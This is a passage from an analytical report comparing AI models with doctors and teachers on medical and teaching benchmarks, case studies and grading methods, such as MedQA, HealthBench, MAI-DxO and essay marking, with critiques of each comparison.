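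Licensing exams elsewhere give similar results. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 95.2% across the three steps of the US exam. It presents this as a sign of readiness for high-stakes clinical reasoning, but an exam score is far from enough to show that.

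The best models have probably reached test parity with experts on MedQA. They score 7.7 points above the expert figure of 87%, and the low end of their confidence interval is 93.3%. The expert figure is the weak part of the comparison, since Nananukul and Kejriwal took it from earlier work and give no interval for it.

The same models do worse against experts on other benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model scored 83.8%, below the expert figure of 90%. On PubMedQA, where the task is to judge whether a study's abstract supports a claim, the best model scored 81.6%, compared with 78% for experts, but GPT-4 had already scored 81.2% in 2023. The study included no Claude or Gemini model, so the best scores across all models may be somewhat higher.

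### Could the models have memorised the answers?

MedQA's questions have been online for years, and developers train LLMs on much of the internet. When a model's training data includes test questions, researchers call the test contaminated, and a high score may reflect memorization.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for contamination by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this for about a quarter of the questions. This could be a sign of contamination, but a model might also infer the question from unusual options. If the four options are all drugs for gout, a decent medical student could guess roughly what the question was.

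Models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. For a model that reconstructs a quarter of the questions, losing that whole advantage would lower its total score by less than 2 points. Every model also got most of its marks from questions it couldn't reconstruct. The test can't rule out contamination, because a model might have seen questions it can't reproduce, but it makes it unlikely that memory explains most of the score.

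Testing models on new questions is a more direct check for memorisation. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues gave five models 50 published questions in medical genetics and 50 unreleased questions they wrote themselves. The models got 97.7% right overall. They scored 1.4 percentage points lower on the new questions, with a 90% interval from 4.1 points lower to 1.3 points higher. That whole interval is within the 5-point margin the researchers set in advance. This is decent evidence against memorisation, at least for textbook genetics, but a 5-point margin is generous when the models got only 2.3% of answers wrong.

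In that study, five questions produced more than one error, and on each of these the models that erred all chose the same wrong option. A hospital that asked a second model to check the first might therefore get less protection than it expected.

### What happens when the question changes

An exam is supposed to measure medical reasoning. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure, and one way to check it is to change a question so that the same reasoning should still work.

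In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. A model that had worked out, for example, that a patient only needed reassurance should notice that reassurance was no longer listed and choose the new option. Accuracy fell for all six models, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops.

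Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones still have the problem. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), removing the correct answer lowered accuracy in 21 of 23 set-ups, and the best performer fell from 82.5% to 67.0%. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5, on 100 MedQA questions. The prompt let the models decline if no option was right, but all four sometimes picked a wrong one. Shuffling the options alone didn't lower accuracy, so the models weren't relying on the position of the answer.

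Bedi and colleagues read their result as a sign that models match patterns rather than reason. I'd be surprised if that were the whole explanation, since these experiments had no human comparison, and people also find "none of the above" questions harder. Exam candidates learn to choose the best option listed, even when they would prefer a different answer. Still, the drop does show a weakness that matters in a clinic, where the right diagnosis may not be on the list.

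Nananukul and Kejriwal went further and removed the answer options. Average accuracy across three sets of questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna was still the strongest model, but its accuracy dropped from about 90% to about 66% (the second figure is derived from the study's table of costs). Google's two specialist medical models lost the most. Some of the fall is an artefact, because a question that asks which of the following is false makes no sense without the list. But a doctor has to come up with a diagnosis without being given options, and the multiple-choice scores clearly overstate how often the models can do that.

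Questions with pictures can also be flawed, because models can beat chance on them without seeing the pictures. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the researchers had checked and judged unanswerable without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. Part of this may be legitimate, because a patient's age and history make some diagnoses more likely. The older GPT-4o mostly refused to answer when the image was missing and scored 3.4%, the lowest mark on that test, even though refusing was the most sensible response.

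### Grading written answers

Patients don't ask multiple-choice questions, so newer benchmarks have the model write an answer, which is then graded against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. OpenAI had 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries write the rubrics. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, and that the conversations came partly from AI and partly from people trying to make the models fail.

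The scoring works like this:

1. The model reads a conversation and writes the next reply.
2. A second model, GPT-4.1, goes through the rubric and marks each criterion as met or not met.
3. The points for the criteria that were met are added up. A criterion that describes a mistake carries negative points.
4. The total is divided by the most points the reply could have earned.

Suppose a woman writes that her father's speech has been slurred since breakfast. A hypothetical rubric might give 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance now, 5 for asking exactly when the slurring started and 3 for plain language, and subtract 8 for suggesting that they wait and see. A plainly worded reply that tells her to call an ambulance now but doesn't ask about timing gets 13 out of 18, or 72%. Adding that the symptoms may pass if he lies down for an hour lowers the score to 5, or 28%.

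OpenAI's o3 scored 60% at the benchmark's launch, against 32% for GPT-4o from August 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians could improve the 2024 models' answers by editing them, but the answers they wrote alone scored lowest. By April 2025, the newest models beat the physicians without any editing. OpenAI pointed out that doctors don't normally write chat replies. A doctor with thirty seconds on the phone might only tell a patient's daughter to call an ambulance, which is good medicine but would get a mediocre score on the benchmark.

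OpenAI found that GPT-4.1, the HealthBench grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but that isn't a very high bar. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. That is better than chance, but not by as much as one would hope. The physicians marked criteria as met about 77% of the time, and two people marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases.

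The graders agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. Disagreement was highest on whether a reply had asked for enough context (30.0%) and on emergency referrals (25.8%), both among the most important issues for safety. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases could therefore help, but only a little, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

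Having a rubric seems to help the grader. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to avoid contamination, compared its rubric-based grader with a model that judged each answer as a whole. The rubric-based scores had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for the whole-answer scores.

OpenAI followed up in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research. In about a third of its examples, doctors were trying to find weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians.

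OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, compared replies written by physicians with replies from several models. A separate panel of physicians rated all 3,500 replies. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians and found that it missed fewer warning signs.

All these results come from the company that built the test, chose the comparison and sells the winning product. I still think they are probably right on the narrow point that current models write better replies to health questions than most doctors type when asked, because the lead is large and the panel's verdict doesn't depend on an AI grader.

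### Scoring harm

The NOHARM benchmark, which Wu and colleagues built from doctors' questions to specialists, scores medical advice by the harm it could cause. The team, based mainly at Stanford and Harvard, narrowed 4,356 questions to 100 cases in ten specialties. They used eight LLMs to list everything a doctor might conceivably do in each case, merged the duplicates, and had physicians rate the remaining 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as a harm, and so does recommending one rated 3 or lower. The further the rating is from 5, the worse the harm. For a simple urinary infection, a good plan would include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, while a bad one might include opioids or a trip to the emergency department.

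The list of actions originated with LLMs, so it may undervalue a good idea that only a person would have. The team checked its AI grader for favouritism and found that graders from Anthropic and Google still ranked OpenAI's models first.

The safest systems were clinical products that look up medical references before they answer. As a group, they beat the four best general-purpose models. Having one model review another's advice also helped if the final reviewer was strong. Teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work. A prompt that asked for complete advice improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical products worse, so a model's safety ranking can change with its instructions.

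NOHARM is better protected against contamination than MedQA. The team published some of the cases and kept the rest private. To see how contamination would affect scores, they made two models memorise the public cases, and both became nearly perfect on those but not on the private ones. None of the other models they tested showed that pattern.

### Tests of teaching

Teaching benchmarks arrived later than medical ones, and fewer people use them. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre et al., 2025) introduced the closest thing to a licensing exam, the Pedagogy Benchmark. It takes multiple-choice questions from professional development exams for teachers, on topics such as teaching strategies and assessment, with a separate set on special educational needs. The 97 models tested scored between 28% and 89%.

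These questions test knowledge of teaching. A model could correctly answer that pupils remember more when they retrieve an answer from memory, and still give a stuck pupil the answer. Tutoring benchmarks are meant to detect this by having the model respond to a pupil.

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can solve a maths problem, find the mistake in a pupil's working, and write what a tutor should say next. To grade the tutoring replies, the researchers trained a scoring model to tell expert teachers' replies from those of novices. They found that skill at solving problems didn't readily carry over to good teaching. The two seemed to trade off, as models specialised for tutoring lost some of their problem-solving ability. Models also did worse in longer conversations.

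The way developers train chatbots may partly explain this. A user who asks a question usually wants the answer, so the model learns to give it. But a good tutor who sees that a pupil has added the denominators will often ask how many sixths make a half, then wait for the pupil to work it out.

*TutorBench* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, uses the same kind of rubric grading as HealthBench. Its 1,490 examples test three tasks in high-school subjects: explaining something to a confused student, giving feedback on written work, and offering hints. None of the 16 models in the original test scored above 56%, though newer models may well have passed that. A low score wouldn't show that AI falls short of teachers unless teachers had answered the same examples under the same rubrics, since even doctors with no time limit scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional.

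Tutors need subject knowledge, but it is a poor predictor of how well they tutor. An AI that gets every question right on a maths exam might be a good tutor, or it might only be able to give students the answers.

### Asking experts instead of testing

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has tried to measure AI by showing test questions to computer scientists and asking whether current systems could answer them, without running the systems themselves. The project has applied this method to school tests and nursing tasks. It is appealing for nursing because physical care, such as helping a bedridden patient, can't be tested by prompting a chatbot.

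The results on adult literacy and numeracy show how unreliable expert ratings of AI can be. OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* compares two rounds of ratings, with 11 experts in the first and up to 15 in the second. By majority vote, the share of literacy questions that AI could answer rose from 55% to 80%, consistent with progress in the field. The share of numeracy questions fell by 14 percentage points, even though AI had surely not become worse at arithmetic.

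The most likely explanation is that the experts had changed their idea of what they were rating. The second round asked about one hypothetical system that could handle the whole test, and some experts took this to mean a system as flexible as a person. The average rating from one of them, Vasile Rus, fell from 70% to 2%. Among the six experts who took part in both rounds, the majority verdict on numeracy went up.

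Even so, the experts' 2021 forecast that AI would be able to answer every literacy question by 2026 was bold. Experts can disagree widely about what AI can already do when they have different systems in mind, which matters when reading surveys of their opinions.

### Placing models on a human scale

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to combine. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind built a common scale, known as the Rosetta Stone. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, which allows ranking two models that never took the same test. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to this scale by treating each group as a model and entering its published scores.

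| Group | Score on the scale | When leading models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not reached in the data |
| Top performer | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, at 2.81, so the table already leaves out the newest systems. The forecast extends the recent trend in a straight line, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

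That interval is much too narrow. Most of the human groups rest on two to four scores each. The "top performers" on technical benchmarks are a top player of a geography-guessing game and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90% on a set of maths problems. Going from GPT-5's 2.81 in August 2025 to 4.53 in October 2027 means gaining about 0.8 a year. With only two data points, the estimate for top performers could easily be off by 0.4, which would shift the date by about six months, more than the interval extends in either direction.

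The scale also covers only technical and scientific benchmarks. The Policy Lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, many of them tests of common sense, because they were easy for people and hard for AI. With those included, the average human ranked above the domain experts, because average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests and experts had mostly taken the hard science ones. Removing them was reasonable for the purpose, but doctors and teachers use a lot of common sense.

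When the Policy Lab posted its results on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the claims clearly couldn't be true in some sense, because average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The Policy Lab replied that it had claimed only that real experts who took these tests with limited time scored worse than the leading models. It had never claimed that models could replace experts at work.

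I think both are right, and the problem is the label "domain expert". Employment is a slow and noisy measure of ability, since law, habit and price also affect who keeps a job. But "domain expert" suggests someone who can do the work, and the people given that label mostly answered multiple-choice science questions. None of the scores came from practising doctors seeing patients or teachers teaching a class.

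## AI and experts judged on the same cases

Comparisons on realistic cases are closer to real work than exams are, because expert judges can give credit for any sensible answer. AI programs have done well in these comparisons since the 1970s.

### A program that matched specialists in 1979

MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections. Its developers wrote specialists' knowledge into several hundred if–then rules. Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). Meningitis is an infection around the brain that can kill within a day, and doctors often have to choose drugs before they know which organism is responsible.

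Each case had ten prescriptions, one from MYCIN, five from Stanford specialists, three from trainees and one from the patient's original doctors. The Stanford participants worked from the same written summaries as MYCIN, could consult any textbooks and had no time limit. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions without knowing that any of them came from a computer.

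The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the medical student. MYCIN covered every treatable organism, as did three of the specialists and the original doctors.

These results are good evidence that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists, but not that it was better. It beat the best of them by only 2 ratings out of 80, and there were only ten cases. The judges also disagreed so much that no prescriber could have got close to 100%. In one case, most judges agreed with MYCIN's choice of tuberculosis drugs, but two called it unacceptable.

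Doctors never adopted MYCIN for routine care, partly because using it would have taken so much work. In the test, somebody had already examined the patient, decided that the problem was probably meningitis, and written a summary. At the bedside, a doctor would have had to do all that and then spend perhaps half an hour typing answers to MYCIN's questions. Hospitals kept their records on paper, so the program couldn't look anything up. Yu and colleagues also left open whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost, who would be legally responsible, and whether patients would do any better.

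LLMs have removed some of these obstacles because they can read ordinary notes and cover nearly all of medicine, and many hospitals now keep electronic records. But legal responsibility and the effect on patients are open questions, and most case comparisons still start from information that a person has collected.

### OpenAI's o1 against physicians

The broadest recent comparison is by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April. It tested OpenAI's o1 series, the company's first models built to reason at length before answering. Five of its six experiments used written cases and an early version called o1-preview:

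| Task | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses for 143 puzzling published cases | included the right one in 78.3% | lower, on a subset of 101 cases |
| Explain the reasoning in 20 virtual cases | perfect score on 78 of 80 answers | attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| Decide what to do next in 5 cases | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnose 6 unpublished cases | 97% | 74% |
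| Estimate the probability of disease in 5 cases | about the same as GPT-4 | much more varied |

(Attending physicians are fully trained, and the percentages for the 5 and 6 cases are medians.)

The claim in the paper's abstract that the AI outperformed physicians in all the experiments is a bit too strong. On the six unpublished cases, the AI's estimated lead was 20.2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9. Some diagnoses in the virtual cases were "cannot-miss", meaning they could kill a patient if overlooked, and the AI did not list significantly more of these than the physicians did.

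The abstract also mentions a baseline of hundreds of physicians. Most of them are counted only in the probability experiment, which reused earlier answers from 553 practitioners, including 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All 553 had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. Their answers varied far more than the AI's, so a patient's estimated risk could depend heavily on which practitioner she saw.

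The most dramatic result is the AI's score of 89% against the physicians' 34% on decisions about treatment and further tests. The gap is far too large to be chance (the interval for the difference runs from 38 to 59 points), but it may overstate the AI's advantage in practice. The physicians' scores came from an earlier study. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary version of the paper, describes how two physicians graded the AI's answers separately, using the earlier study's rubrics, so they weren't comparing unlabelled answers from both sides. The rubrics may also reward steps that a doctor would take without writing them down, and the physicians would presumably do better with real patients than they did on these realistic cases.

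Memorisation is a smaller worry. The AI did slightly worse on published cases that appeared after its training data ended (73.5%, compared with 79.8% on earlier cases), but the difference could easily be due to chance. It also did very well on the six unpublished cases, which had never been available to learn from.

### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

The sixth experiment used real patients' records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The team randomly selected patients who came to the emergency department during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general ward or intensive care. The final analysis covered 76 of them.

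Two attending physicians and o1 each read the same text from the patient's record at three stages: triage (when a nurse decides how quickly a patient needs to see a doctor), the emergency doctor's assessment, and admission to the hospital. At each stage, they each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians settled the true diagnosis by reading each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and then graded the lists.

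To hide whether a doctor or a chatbot had written each answer, the team used software to turn every answer into a plain ranked list and spell out abbreviations, since one like "PE" could suggest a doctor. One grader said "can't tell" about the source of 84% of the lists, and the other said so for 94%.

This was the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
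|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI led the better physician by nine patients at triage and two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. At admission, the two physicians were seven patients apart, a larger gap than the AI's lead over the better one. An experiment with only two physicians is weak evidence about physicians in general.

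Both were also specialists in internal medicine, who treat adults on hospital wards, rather than emergency doctors. That is a reasonable choice for a second opinion on someone about to be admitted, but a comparison at triage should ideally include people who work in triage.

The AI also had a lot of human help. By the second stage, the record contained the emergency doctor's examination and reasoning, and by the third it contained the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. The comparison was fair because the physicians read the same notes, but it tested whether an AI can improve on a diagnosis after other people have worked on the case. That is much easier than examining a confused patient who can't explain what hurts. Brodeur and colleagues point out that clinicians also use information that text leaves out, such as how distressed a patient looks or sounds.

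Emergency department staff also have to decide who can wait, who can go home, and what to do in the next ten minutes, and these decisions can matter more than the diagnosis. The study included only patients who stayed in hospital, so it can't show whether the AI would have kept in too many people who could safely have gone home.

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December, so both were well out of date by the time the paper appeared. A current model would probably do better on the same records, though there isn't much room for improvement at admission. The word "superhuman" was used for the performance of o1-preview and o1 in the preliminary version, but not in the published paper.

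### Choosing questions and tests

In most of these experiments, the AI received whatever information the case writer or the hospital had already gathered. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to ask for it. The test works roughly like this:

1. The system reads a short opening description, such as a patient's age and main complaint.
2. It asks a question, orders a test, or commits to a diagnosis.
3. A second AI model, which has the full case file, supplies only the information requested. If the file doesn't contain an answer, the model can invent a plausible one.
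4. Each test adds to a running bill based on US prices.
5. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a grader compares it with the one in the file.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an existing LLM play a panel of doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. Others track costs and check for mistakes. The panel then agrees on the next step.

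In the summer of 2025, Microsoft first announced results for an AI system tested on 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to eWeek's *The Rise of the AI Doctor*, the system got 85.5% right, while 21 physicians averaged 19.9%. *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (Mikhail, 2025) reported the company's claim that this made the system four times more accurate than doctors. But the doctors had worked alone, without reference books or any digital tools, and no one should investigate a rare disease that way.

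In the peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, the doctors could use reference materials. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that the doctors got 36% right and MAI-DxO got 83%. MAI-DxO's accuracy was about 2.3 times the doctors', down from more than four times in the original comparison. Other differences between the studies may explain some of the drop, but it fits the suspicion that the original comparison was unfair.

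The gap is still large, and specialists might have narrowed it further. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that patients like these usually see specialists or whole teams, while the study compared the system with generalists working individually. The journal could publish the cases only because doctors eventually diagnosed them. The results suggest that MAI-DxO beats a generalist working alone with a textbook on cases that generalists would normally refer.

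The new study also includes 325 emergency cases, of which MAI-DxO got 80% right and the doctors 47%. The organisers chose patients who had been admitted with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis, so they were not typical emergency patients. The records come from the same Boston hospital that Brodeur and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The answer key for these cases may also be unreliable. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed cases contain mistakes at the same rate and nobody has fixed them, a system that was always right would score about 82%. Scores above 80% would then be hard to interpret. The corrections could be minor, though, in which case an always-right system would score higher.

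Much of the credit belongs to the underlying models. UA.News and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* give these results for the difficult cases:

| Model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 46.4% | nearly 69% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 72% | nearly 87% |

On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel. On the difficult cases, the newer GPT-5.5 oddly did worse than GPT-5 when both worked without the panel, but it gained 15 points with the panel's help. The order in which a model requests information can evidently matter as much as its medical knowledge.

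The MAI-DxO panel also cut testing costs by roughly $3,000 per difficult case, from about $8,400 with GPT-5 alone. In the 2025 version, one setting cost $2,396 per case, less than the physicians' $2,963, and was right about 80% of the time, but the most accurate setting, at 85.5%, cost $7,184. These costs don't include the patient's time and discomfort, and a system that ignores the pain and delay of an extra biopsy may order too many.

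### Interviewing an actor

Many diagnoses depend on what patients say, and patients rarely describe their symptoms in textbook order. Google tested how well AMIE, an LLM system trained for medical conversations, could interview patients. The test used a format from medical schools, in which students move between actors who play patients with scripted illnesses.

Twenty primary care physicians and AMIE, an AI system, interviewed actors playing patients by text chat across 159 scenarios. The actors didn't know which they were talking to. AMIE's first choice of diagnosis was right in 78% of scenarios, compared with 66% for the physicians, and its top three included the right diagnosis in 90%, compared with 76% for the physicians. Specialists who read the conversations preferred AMIE on most measures of quality. The actors did too, including on empathy.

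Text chat favored the AI, because doctors are used to talking and many type slowly or tersely. They also can't comfort a frightened patient in a chat window by sitting down and putting away their phones. The actors remembered their scripts, while real patients may forget a drug they take every day or lie about how much they drink. Still, AMIE had to decide what to ask, so this is stronger evidence of skill than a diagnosis from a case that has already been written up. The version tested used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, so a current system would probably do better. Inc. Russia reports that Google has since tried AMIE in real urgent-care visits.

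### Emergencies that ChatGPT sent home

A system that is good at naming diseases can still give bad advice about how urgent they are. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published in *Nature Medicine* a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for the public. They wrote 60 cases and turned them into 960 conversations by varying details such as the patient's sex and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. Physicians decided in advance how urgently each patient needed care.

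In a widely reported finding, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, not 52% of all cases, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than those patients needed. If 5 in every 100 people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms need an emergency department, it would under-triage two or three of the 100. That is still about half of the emergencies, which would be a terrible record for an emergency service.

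The system recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions but did badly when the danger was less obvious. It told some patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. The 52% is based on a fairly small number of different emergencies, because the 960 conversations were variations on only 60 cases.

Most of the LLMs in *Sense and Sensitivity* had the opposite problem and escalated too often. Both results can be right, because developers can shift the balance between missed emergencies and false alarms through training or instructions. A model that is excellent at diagnosis may still miss too many emergencies or raise too many false alarms.

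Experienced doctors also seem better than LLMs at adjusting their judgement when they learn something new. A script concordance test checks this by describing a patient and a plan, such as giving a clot-dissolving drug, then adding one fact. The candidate says how much the fact strengthens or weakens the case for the plan, and earns points for agreeing with a panel of experts. In 2025 McCoy and colleagues found that LLMs did considerably worse on these questions than on multiple-choice exams. The models roughly matched medical students but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. They tended to choose extreme answers, as if every new fact had to change the plan. Those models are now old, so current ones may have closed some of the gap. The test also rewards agreement with the panel, which may not always be right.

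### Does a doctor with AI beat the AI?

The trials on written cases mostly haven't found that a doctor and an AI do better together than either would alone, even though each can catch the other's mistakes.

Goh and colleagues ran two of these trials, and Brodeur and colleagues reused their cases and scores. In the first, from 2024, 50 generalist physicians diagnosed up to six cases each. The half with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and the half with ordinary resources 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the second trial, 92 physicians decided what to do next for five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 41% and those without it 34%, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Access to GPT-4 helped physicians a little with decisions and hardly at all with diagnosis, and physicians using it did not outscore GPT-4 alone in either trial.

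The physicians in the first trial gained almost nothing from a tool that was right far more often than they were. Many probably used it like a search engine, asking about a detail instead of giving it the whole case. They may also have trusted their own first impression when the tool disagreed.

Designing the AI for collaboration seems to help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that offered its own opinion and laid out where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Clinicians with ordinary resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion after forming their own scored 82%, and those who saw it first scored 85%. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either pairing.

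A little algebra shows why the pair has such trouble winning. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right. Suppose the doctor corrects a share *r* of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct answers. The pair's accuracy is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r.

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *af*. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, *r* has to be more than nine times *f*. To improve on the AI alone, a doctor who catches a third of its mistakes must overrule fewer than 1 in 27 of its correct answers. If the AI improves to 95%, the limit is 1 in 57.

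Most doctors can't be that selective about overruling the AI when they have to judge every answer on its merits. They might manage it if they overruled the AI only for a specific reason, such as seeing that the patient was turning blue. Written cases give the doctor no such extra information, so these trials are close to the worst setting for showing what a doctor adds. A doctor who prevents one fatal mistake may be worth having even if she lowers the average score.

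### Marking essays

Marking is the part of teaching that most resembles a case comparison in medicine. A school can give the same essays to a teacher and an AI and compare the marks. But essays have no true mark to check against, so researchers usually test whether the AI agrees with a human marker about as closely as two human markers agree with each other.

A common measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for marks on a scale. It takes the average squared difference between two markers' scores, *D*, and compares it with the difference expected if someone had shuffled one marker's scores at random, *D*₀:

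κ = 1 − D/D₀

The formula squares the differences, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. If two teachers' marks have an average squared difference of 0.5, and shuffling the marks would give 2, their kappa is 0.75.

Computers roughly matched humans on this measure well before LLMs. In a 2012 contest sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation, which used thousands of American school essays, the best programs agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with one another. Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, later worked with some students to build a generator that strung long words together into nonsense, and commercial marking programs gave the results high scores. The programs had learned features that usually go with good writing, such as length and vocabulary, and human markers had never needed to guard against essays that had those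 features but no meaning.

An LLM is much harder to fool in this way, because it can follow an argument. But in early tests it was somewhat less reliable than a second teacher. In 2024 Tamara Tate and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, had ChatGPT mark about 1,800 school essays. It gave exactly the same mark as a person about 40% of the time, while two people agreed about 50% of the time. ChatGPT was usually within one point, but that is easy on a six-point scale, since a marker who gave every essay a 3 would be within a point on every essay that deserved a 2, 3 or 4.

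Comments also matter more to most pupils than marks do. In *Comparing the quality of human and ChatGPT feedback of students' writing*, Steiss, Tate and colleagues evaluated 200 pieces of feedback from trained teachers and 200 from ChatGPT on the same history essays. The teachers' comments were better on four of five measures, including accuracy and choosing what the pupil most needed to work on. ChatGPT did slightly better at tying its comments to the marking criteria. The differences were modest, and the study used GPT-3.5, which is now long outdated. A current model could well write better comments than the teachers, especially those with many essays to mark in little time.

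AI has therefore probably reached case parity in low-stakes marking, or is very close, though there is still much less evidence than for diagnosis. Nobody seems to have run a study of marking like the one Brodeur and colleagues ran in emergency medicine, comparing a recent model with ordinary teachers and using judges who don't know whose work they are reading. Researchers also can't check a mark against a later finding, as they can check a diagnosis against what the patient turned out to have.

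### Rating tutors from transcripts

Researchers can judge tutoring similarly by having experienced teachers read conversations and rate the tutor. The largest exercises mostly compare AIs with one another. In 2025 Google had 189 educators play the part of pupils and talk to pairs of AI tutors without knowing which companies had made them. Educators who compared the two preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73% of the match-ups. No human tutor took part, so the results can help a school choose between products but can't show whether AI tutors match human ones.

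Studies that include people suggest that deciding what to do is harder than finding the words. Wang, Demszky and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, asked experienced teachers to annotate 700 real tutoring conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake. For each one, a teacher identified the likely misunderstanding, picked a strategy and gave a reason. GPT-4 then wrote replies with and without these decisions. Judges much preferred the replies based on the teachers' decisions.

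A pupil who writes that 0.35 is bigger than 0.4 might think that longer decimals are larger, or she might have misread the question. A tutor who guesses wrong can give a clear explanation of something she already understands. Raters reading the transcript can easily admire the explanation without noticing the wrong guess, and the adult playing the pupil can't report what a real child would have learned. Fluent tutors therefore probably do better on transcript ratings than they would on pupils' later test scores.

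### GDPval and the missing teachers

OpenAI's GDPval applies the same idea to general office work. Experienced professionals supply tasks from their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and their finished versions. An AI attempts each task from the same instructions and files. Another professional from the same occupation then compares the two unlabeled versions and picks the better one or calls it a tie. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations.

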